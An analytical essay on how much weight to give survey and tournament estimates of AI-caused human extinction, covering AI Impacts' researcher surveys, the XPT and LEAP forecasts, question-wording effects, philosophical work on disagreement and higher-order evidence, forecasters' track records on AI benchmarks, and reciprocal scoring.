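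The objection is fair for the question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, which is conditional on such machines existing, because that condition makes the chance of disaster higher than it is overall. But the three extinction questions have no such condition, and their medians were no lower. Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

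We can also estimate how much people like Dietterich could skew the result by not responding. Grace mentions an informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had reasons connected with their opinions. Suppose that all of these people think the risk is zero, and that the other non-respondents think much as the respondents do. The objectors would then be 10% of the 85% who didn't answer, or 8.5% of everybody invited. Including them would lower the median to roughly the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which Grace says is still 5%. The 10% figure is shaky because only twelve people answered the poll, but it would take a much larger boycott to bring the median close to zero.

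Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to answer the survey, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for the low participation of this second group would raise the survey's estimates of that risk.

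Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey than AI Impacts', in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns and sorted the written answers by hand. The researchers mostly wrote about immediate social problems, and extinction was not their main worry. Grace points out that the survey had a response rate of 4%. Even with a perfect sample, though, this result and AI Impacts' could both be right, because somebody who thinks that AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of ending in disaster may well write about misinformation when asked what worries them. LEAP's experts similarly gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster and a 2% chance of the catastrophe by 2050.

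### How much depends on the wording

AI researchers' forecasts can change a great deal when the question changes a little. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two events sound almost identical. Researchers put even odds on the first milestone 17 years away when AI Impacts gave them probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when it gave them years and asked for probabilities.

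These effects are large, but far smaller than the nearly millionfold drop in the XPT's public survey when people answered in odds alongside examples of rare events. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5% estimate would be almost meaningless.

To Grace's knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, in a sample of the public, so it apparently remains untested on AI experts. The different versions of AI Impacts' extinction question vary the event but not the form of the answer. They show that AI researchers' answers stay similar when the event changes, but not whether the answers would change if respondents gave odds instead of percentages.

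Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% mean one in a million. Someone with a minuscule number in mind who felt obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to express tiny numbers. These are good arguments against the idea that people know their real estimate but write it down badly. They are weaker if neither answer is a true estimate because people have no precise number in mind and take a cue from the form, as some members of the public apparently did.

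Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, not the much lower ones we would expect if reflection led people to tiny probabilities. But they may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried. AI Impacts or LEAP could cheaply test whether the question format changes the answers by giving a random half of their experts the odds format, with the same list of examples, and comparing the two groups.

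Reports can misdescribe the results of even carefully written questions. For some subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute asks panellists to predict what the panel will later conclude. For instance, it asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute corrected the first LEAP report after a reader pointed out that it had misdescribed a question of this sort. If a forecaster expects 30% of panellists to call AI progress rapid, that figure is a predicted share of the panel, not the probability of rapid progress. The same forecaster may think it very unlikely that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

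### Is 5% a low estimate?

The same median of 5% has been cited as both alarming and comforting. Gizmodo misreported it as a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The question about losing control had a median of 10%, and none of the questions was limited to extinction. Asked in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) whether 5% was good or bad news, Grace called it "totally bad news". But the results also offer some reassurance, since the typical researcher thinks disaster is unlikely, and 68.3% of those in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

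These readings are compatible, because one is about what will probably happen and the other is about what is worth preventing. Calling 5% high or low requires a benchmark. One possibility comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. According to IDM, many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. LEAP's experts give far lower probabilities, 0.3% by 2030 and 1% if progress is rapid. But LEAP defines a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, and a limit suitable for ordinary industrial disasters would be much too high for that.

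The claim that experts give low estimates is therefore a fair description of what LEAP's experts think about the next few years, but it is misleading about the century as a whole. The well-known figure of less than 1% for extinction came from superforecasters, not experts. Among the conference authors, answers of 10% or more were too common to be a fringe view.

The surveys are more reliable as a record of what researchers believe than as a measurement of the risk. As Grace points out, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The 2023 survey refutes that even if every estimate in it is badly wrong. Arguing that the danger is only 5%, or at least 5%, requires trusting the number itself, and the respondents who supplied it gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event.

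## Does a forecaster's number add anything once the reasons are known?

Most AI researchers who answer a survey give only a number, but the XPT's participants also explained theirs. Someone who has read the superforecasters' explanations and still puts the risk of extinction at 10% has to decide whether their 0.38% forecast is a further reason to lower that estimate.

Probability theory gives an exact condition. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, R the reasons that the reader has seen, and J the forecaster's judgement, for instance that the risk is low. J adds nothing to R if

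P(J | R, H) = P(J | R, not H)

If a forecaster with a given set of reasons would be just as likely to call the risk low in a world where AI is going to cause extinction as in one where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1. The reasons then screen off the forecaster's judgement, which means that learning the judgement leaves the reader's odds where the reasons put them.

A judgement that adds nothing for a reader who knows the reasons can still be strong evidence for someone who doesn't. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky 2007) illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, while it runs, gives the pavement a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change this, because the time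 of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. That person shouldn't average the 90% with the 9%, and for the same reason a reader can't settle the question about AI by averaging 10% with 0.38%. The right answer depends on how the forecasters' number is connected to the reasons the reader already knows.

### The case that reasons screen off opinions

Yudkowsky compares a famous geologist with a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage. This is because when something is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence changes experts' minds. A listener who knows only what the expert believes has to infer the evidence from the belief,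 and then the truth from the evidence, but the first inference is unnecessary if the listener can examine the evidence directly.

Kelly (2006) makes a related argument about double-counting in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. Suppose a superforecaster lists every reason for thinking that the risk is low. The list won't include the forecaster's own belief that the risk is low, because the forecaster drew that belief from the reasons on it. A reader who accepts the list and then adds the belief as another reason is counting something that the forecaster didn't. Kelly compares this to car insurance. Insurers consider whether a driver is a teenager because teenagers are, on average, more reckless. If an insurer somehow knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would be a mistake to give further weight to the driver's age.

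Kelly thinks agreement among many people doesn't change this. One of his examples uses Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice on which philosophers are roughly evenly divided. He imagines another possible world where the arguments are the same but everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favor one side. He thinks it extremely doubtful that a student of the puzzle should reach a different answer in that world than in ours. The example is persuasive partly because Kelly stipulates that nothing deep explains the consensus. If everyone agreed because they were good at such puzzles, the student would have a reason to take the consensus into account, and people who cite superforecasters think their case is like this.

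Kelly and Yudkowsky both limit the argument. Kelly says that the double-counting point isn't decisive, and he mainly discusses disagreement between "epistemic peers", who know the evidence equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. He thinks some deference is appropriate when somebody else has studied the evidence more carefully or is less biased. Superforecasters are supposed to be better than most people at judging evidence, and a reader who accepts this can't use Kelly's argument to dismiss them. Yudkowsky assumes that the listener can follow the technical arguments. He also accepts that, even when he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes make the same statement about probability, Jaynes deserves slightly more trust because he has fifty more years of experience.

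If the argument works, it applies to high estimates too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists some well-known people's estimates of the risk from AI, including Yudkowsky's, which is above 95%. By the reasoning in Yudkowsky's own essay, anyone who has read and understood his case for expecting extinction should barely change their own estimate after hearing that figure.

### The reverse claim

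Some philosophers' views seem to require the opposite, that once a person has judged the evidence, they have only the judgement to go on. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, identifies this principle behind several popular theories and argues that it is false. The principle does have some appeal. A sensible person's judgement is evidence for other people, so it seems it should be evidence for that person too. But counting both the judgement and the evidence behind it looks like double-counting, and one way to avoid this is to let the judgement replace the evidence.

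For a reader of the XPT, this would make the forecasters' track record decisive. The reader would set the arguments aside and choose between two opinions, 10% and 0.38%, by asking which judge is more reliable. Few readers could claim a better record than a superforecaster's.

Weatherson describes someone who is usually wrong about a certain subject, even after taking advice. This person consults nine experts, who all say the same thing, and comes to agree with them. If the person's judgement replaced the evidence, they would have only their own unreliable opinion to go on and would have to give up the belief. That seems wrong, because the experts' agreement still supports it.

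The failure of this principle doesn't prove that reasons screen off opinions. In Weatherson's account, a person who disagrees with an equal has their own judgement, the other person's judgement, and the evidence. The two judgements may roughly cancel, but the evidence remains. *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (Kelly 2010) defends a similar position, the Total Evidence View, on which the right response to a disagreement depends on everything available, including the original evidence and people's opinions about it. This also seems the most sensible view for the AI case. A reader who reached 10% by careful thought shouldn't discard that reasoning because the superforecasters said 0.38%, but their forecast may still be some evidence.

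### What the reasons may leave out

A forecaster's number could add something because the forecaster knows things that the rationale doesn't mention. Elga (2006) points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* that trusting a weather forecaster means deferring both to her information and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A published rationale removes the need to defer to a forecaster's information only if the rationale is complete. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objects that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. In a comment of his own, Yudkowsky says that climate change involves so many separate observations that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to work out whom to trust. The debate about AI extinction is probably easier to follow, since a diligent reader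 can get through the main arguments in a few weeks, although several depend on disputed technical questions.

The reader can also know things that the forecaster didn't. In another of Elga's examples, the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that her listener has secretly been seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give to rain on learning about the seeding, rather than adopting the 5% or ignoring it. XPT participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, so a reader today has four years of AI progress as extra information. It would be useful to know what the same superforecasters would say now, which can't be determined from the 0.38% alone.

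Even when two people have the same information, one may weigh it better. Yudkowsky concedes that judging a step in an argument can depend on intuitions that nobody could copy without the same thirty years of experience. A superforecaster may have a well-trained sense of how often alarming stories come true but be unable to put much of it into writing.

Another person's opinion can also reveal a mistake in the reader's own thinking. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes two friends who have split restaurant bills in their heads for years and been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend should now be much less sure of $43, despite learning nothing new about the food or the prices. Christensen also imagines a junior doctor who has been awake for 36 hours and learns this from a nurse only after prescribing a treatment. The doctor should recheck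 the prescription, even though the lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence because it concerns how well someone has assessed their other evidence.

This gives Christensen an answer to the double-counting argument. Suppose Alice and Ben have the same evidence, and Alice tells Ben what she has concluded from it. Alice shouldn't treat her own belief as a further reason, as Kelly says, because it can't serve as a check on itself, but it can check Ben's thinking. Her belief can therefore be evidence for Ben even though it isn't evidence for her. By this reasoning, a forecaster's 0.38% can be evidence for the reader even though the forecaster would never list it as a reason.

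Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should change what people believe about the original question. In the main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers say she should lose confidence in her answer. "Steadfasters" say she should dismiss the warning, because her evidence does show that she has enough fuel. "Level-splitters" say she should keep believing that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that belief.

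A level-splitter reading the XPT could say, "The risk is 10%, though I have probably misjudged the arguments and they support a lower figure." This seems a poor basis for action, and most people would expect the speaker to lower their estimate. The steadfast view is easier to defend because, as the encyclopedia entry explains, a perfect reasoner who defers to higher-order evidence will become less accurate on average. But people who have reasoned badly usually feel as confident as people who have reasoned well, so readers can't safely assume that they are perfect reasoners.

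### How modest should a reader be?

Elga defends a demanding form of modesty called the equal weight view. If, before thinking about a question, someone considers a friend as likely as themselves to be right if they disagree, they should still think so after disagreeing. Elga imagines two friends judging a long series of horse races by eye. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after enough disagreements that friend could conclude, absurdly, that they were the better judge without ever having checked who won a race.

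A specialist who is worried about AI can't use the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% as evidence that they are bad at this kind of question, because that assumes the estimate is too low, which is the point in dispute. A sceptic who decides that AI specialists must be biased because they said 3% makes the same mistake. Either of them could appeal to outside evidence, such as past accuracy or how people entered the field.

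Elga makes an exception for answers that are wildly out of range. If one friend says that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and the other says $280, the first can reasonably stick with $28, because answers that seem insane are usually wrong. This exception no longer applies when each side finds the other's answer equally insane, as some people in the AI debate seem to.

The usual complaint about the equal weight view is that it leaves people with no opinions of their own. A reader who considered each of the 88 superforecasters an equal, and weighted every opinion the same, would give their own opinion 1/89 of the total weight. Elga denies that the view leads to absurdity, but he also says he has no general answer to how far to trust a particular adviser, because it differs from subject to subject. That question is the one that matters for AI, because the equal weight view gives a reader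 a rule to follow after deciding that superforecasters are equals or superiors on human extinction, but no way to decide whether they are.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader has studied all the rationales and puts the chance of extinction at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The reader believes that a skilled forecaster, given the same reasons, would say "low" with probability 0.8 if the world is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. The forecaster says "low". That answer is twice as probable in a safe world (a likelihood ratio of 2), so the reader's odds of extinction halve to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5.3%.

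If the reader thought the forecaster would say "low" with probability 0.8 in both worlds, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader's probability would stay at 10%.

The same assumptions also fix what the reader should do if the forecaster says "high".

| Forecaster's answer | Probability if the world is safe | Probability if it isn't | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.3% |
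| "High" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |

Before asking, the reader should expect a 76% chance of hearing "low" and a 24% chance of hearing "high". Weighted by those chances, the two new estimates average 10%, because the reader can't expect in advance that the answer will, on average, lower their estimate. A person who would come down to 5.3% on hearing "low" must therefore be willing to go up to 25% on hearing "high". People who welcome the superforecasters' low figure but would have blamed a high one on too much science fiction aren't treating the forecast as evidence.

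A forecaster's number can still be evidence once the reader knows the stated reasons, because the forecaster may have unwritten information or because the reader may be unsure what the reasons support. Suppose the reader puts the risk at 10% because the arguments, properly weighed, seem equally likely to support 2% or 18%. A good judge of arguments would say "low" 90% of the time if they support 2%, and 30% of the time if they support 18%. Hearing "low" makes the 2% reading three times as likely as the 18% one, so the reader's estimate falls to 6% (three-quarters of 2% plus a quarter of 18%) without any new fact about AI.

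However good the judge is, this reader can't go below 2%, the lowest figure they think the arguments might support. To come down to 0.38%, the reader would have to think that the arguments might support a figure that low, or that the forecaster knows something the rationale leaves out.

### Published rationales and bare answers

Once the XPT superforecasters' reasons are known, probably little of what their numbers add is unwritten information. They were generalists with no special access to AI companies, and they had months to write down what they knew, with the chance of a prize for doing so. But a reader can't learn from the rationales how a superforecaster who had read the specialists' arguments weighed them and arrived at a probability of less than 1%.

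Reading the rationales can also make the number more informative, a possibility that is easy to miss when thinking in terms of screening off. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone outside a field can choose between two specialists who disagree. Sometimes the outsider can judge an argument directly, by checking its premises and whether the conclusion follows. When the material is too technical for that, the outsider can still look at how the specialists respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other never does, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns, though, that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses may sound better informed than they are. Still, an XPT rationale is evidence about its writers as well as about AI. The superforecasters' number deserves more weight than it would have alone if they gave good answers to the specialists'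 best objections, and less if they passed over those objections.

A researcher who enters 5% in a survey form usually gives no rationale, so the number is the reader's only evidence of the researcher's reasons and how they were weighed. In principle, it could be better evidence than a superforecaster's number, because a researcher at a leading company may have seen systems that the public hasn't. But the reader can't tell whether the researcher thought about it for a year or for ten seconds. The unchanging medians in the AI Impacts surveys suggest that some respondents may write 5% whatever happens in AI, in which case their answers would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

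Famous specialists also often give numbers without reasons. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes a post by the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hinton knows a great deal about AI, so a reader might defer to his information, but by his own account he has no special skill at turning it into a probability.

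### Are the numbers worth anything?

Some critics think nobody has such a skill. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that people forecasting AI extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk agrees, and calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Shendruk adds that an estimate made by combining many baseless numbers is also baseless.

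These critics believe, in effect, that the likelihood ratio is always 1. If they are right, no forecast, low or high, should comfort or alarm anyone. Shendruk is mainly objecting to alarming estimates from AI companies, but the objection applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

It isn't clear that Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The lack of past cases explains why nobody can calculate the risk, but some people may still be better than others at judging arguments about it. The friend who gets $45 for the restaurant bill has no special knowledge either, but is worth listening to because the two friends have checked many earlier answers against the correct one. Nobody has done that for forecasts of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case if they mean that people who want others to defer to these numbers must first show that the forecasters are good at judging such risks.

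Harford also worries that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 3% forecast of extinction whether to worry about engineered diseases or about losing control of AI systems, which call for different precautions. The reasons are much more useful than the number for choosing among precautions, though the number matters more for deciding how much to spend in total.

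In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger replies to critics of forecasting that people who make decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state how large they think it is. Once forecasters give a number, someone who is much less worried can say so and explain what the forecasters missed. Karger compares this with inflation, for which economists have surveyed forecasters' expectations for decades. He concedes to the critics that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from a group of people recruited online, and will find it easier to use an analyst's account of how things could go wrong.

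Karger is right that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe has in effect decided that the risk is tiny or that money won't reduce it, and nobody can check its reasoning. This is a reason to write estimates down, even if all of them are poor, but it doesn't show that a reader should move towards somebody else's estimate.

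### Skill and independence

Whether a reader should change their estimate depends first on the forecaster's skill at this kind of question. Elga notes that a person might trust a friend's arithmetic as much as their own but trust that friend less about euthanasia. Superforecasters showed their skill on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. If only a little of that skill carries over to extinction, they might give a low forecast with probability 0.8 if the world is safe and 0.7 if it is doomed. The reader in the worked example would then go from 10% to 8.9%, instead of the 5.3% that the original assumptions gave.

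The forecaster's opinion must also be independent of what the reader has already taken into account. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If these systems learned about the subject from public writing, which includes the human forecasts and the arguments for them, much of their agreement with the human forecasters may be repetition rather than independent support.

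Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion seems to learn nothing from theirs. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind such examples doesn't hold in general. It does hold for pure copying, because a second forecaster who simply repeats the first would have said "low" whether or not a catastrophe was coming. A reader who has already lowered their estimate to 5.3% should therefore leave it there.

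## Does the forecasters' track record carry over to AI catastrophe?

Some of the XPT's shorter-run questions now have answers, so we can check how well its participants forecast AI and whether the more accurate ones were also less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a study of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute counts 172 questions in total, compared with Clancy's 59, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question.

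### Results on AI and on climate technology

Four of the resolved questions were about AI capabilities. Three asked for the best AI score on a standard test: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

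| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts did better on all four outcomes. These outcomes aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and anyone who expected it would have got all four roughly right. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Counting them as a single observation would favour it by about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer 3 to 1.

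Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an experiment described by Sarma and colleagues. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, the forecasts from both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low. By the second year, the AI experts had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

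Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

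The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both hydrogen and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. A general expectation of slow change would produce this pattern. It would also produce a low forecast for human extinction, whatever the forecaster thought of the particular arguments about AI.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

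Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

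The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. This is the most important result for the debate about extinction, because if accurate forecasters had tended to be less worried, that would have been the best available reason to trust the low numbers, while the opposite pattern would have favoured the high ones.

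In the XPT, the tournament that produced the superforecasters' forecast, people who did better on short-run questions were no less worried about extinction than people who did worse. Short-run accuracy in the tournament is therefore not evidence for either the 0.38% or the 3% forecast.

However, the lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than a contrary correlation would be. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on a person's score and can hide a real relationship. The questions may also have been a poor test of whether someone can foresee a new kind of disaster. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule can score well on such questions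 even though it never predicts anything new, and it would give human extinction a probability of zero whatever the actual risk.

Group medians were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians also beat a rule that predicts no change, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Their advantage over individual forecasts is a reason to prefer a group's figure to any one member's, but it supports the experts' 3% as much as the superforecasters' 0.38%.

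### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

LEAP has asked similar questions since mid-2025, so its forecasts can help show whether forecasters have learned from their mistakes since 2022. Several of its forecasts for the end of 2026, or even for 2030, are already out of date.

| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-style maths problems) | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
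| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

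The FrontierMath forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Each problem might take a doctoral student several days, according to the paper. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030. Todd, who supplies the September 2026 score and the revenue figures, was on the panel and forecast 97% for 2030. He expected faster progress than most, but his forecast was still more than three years too late.

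The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less dramatic than it looks. A reader points out in a comment under the article that the test had only 15 hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one. With so few problems, two or three lucky solutions can turn a sensible forecast into a bad one. The other three rows don't have this small-sample problem.

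It can be hard to say whether a forecaster was right, as a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems shows. LEAP asked whether AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the researcher Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems, in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and the organisations behind the Lean proof checker and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

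The 20% forecast may be less of an underestimate than it seems, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and Clay's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Unless a solution was published in 2025, his 2% will prove an excellent forecast, even though AI solved the problem a year before the deadline. Some of the low forecasts for 2030 may reflect the same requirements, since Clay took seven years to award the prize for the only problem that humans had solved.

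Much of superforecasters' skill is in interpreting a tournament's rules, as Mayland did. This skill earns them points but has little to do with judging whether AI is dangerous.

Some forecasters did much better than LEAP's panel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. The respondents' median forecasts for five technical tests were mostly close to the actual results.

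| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030. So a group with high estimates of the risk also has a good short-run record. Todd likewise finds that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he checked.

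If superforecasters' accuracy in geopolitics doesn't establish their view of extinction, though, five good forecasts of test scores don't establish the opposite view. In Epoch AI's sample, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later, but the difference wasn't significant. This result and the XPT's both show that people with very different views of the future can be equally good at predicting the next year.

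Superforecasters have also come to expect more from AI. On LEAP's scale of technological importance, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 in mid-2025 to 7.89 in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. When asked in what year most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they ever do, superforecasters gave a median of 2047 and experts 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The superforecasters who gave the 0.38% forecast therefore held a view of AI progress that superforecasters no longer seem to hold.

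### Reciprocal scoring

Since the XPT couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, it rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might encourage people to look for the truth. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into separate groups, and pay each one according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the others to work hard and get near the right answer should try to do the same.

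In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win money only if they all give the same answer. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. All three could win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, their best strategy is to do it too and say 500 million.

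This depends on the paper's explicit assumption that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer. That may be reasonable for pandemic deaths, but it's clearly false for AI extinction. After superforecasters and experts had worked on the question for months, the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. A hard-working participant therefore had to predict two different answers, at least one of which was wrong.

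The mathematics in the paper shows what happens when people expect others to be mistaken. A forecaster cares somewhat about the truth (with weight *a*) and somewhat about the prize (with weight *b*), and does best by reporting a weighted average:

forecast = (*a* × own best estimate + *b* × what others are expected to say) / (*a* + *b*)

Forecasters who think others are unbiased will expect them to share their estimate, so they will report it honestly. But someone who believes the risk is 5%, expects the others to say 0.5%, and gives both figures equal weight will report 2.75%. The 0.38% comes from answers that the XPT didn't reward, so the scoring shouldn't have distorted it.

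Karger and colleagues list other ways the method can fail. People may be lazy, collude with a friend in the other group, or ignore something they know because they doubt that the others know it. The suggested remedy for the last problem is to use large teams. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%.

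The researchers also tested the method in June 2021, when they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. They randomly offered people prizes for accuracy, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

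The experiment shows that this kind of prize can make people try as hard as an ordinary one on questions that resolve within four weeks. Giving extra weight to the forecasts of people who are best at predicting others assumes that they are also the best at predicting events, which the experiment doesn't show.

That assumption matters because the XPT's best reciprocal scorers were less worried than everyone else, with the top fifth of superforecasters giving extinction a 0.088% chance. Hadshar reports that higher scores went with lower estimates among experts too. The five top-scoring AI experts gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts.

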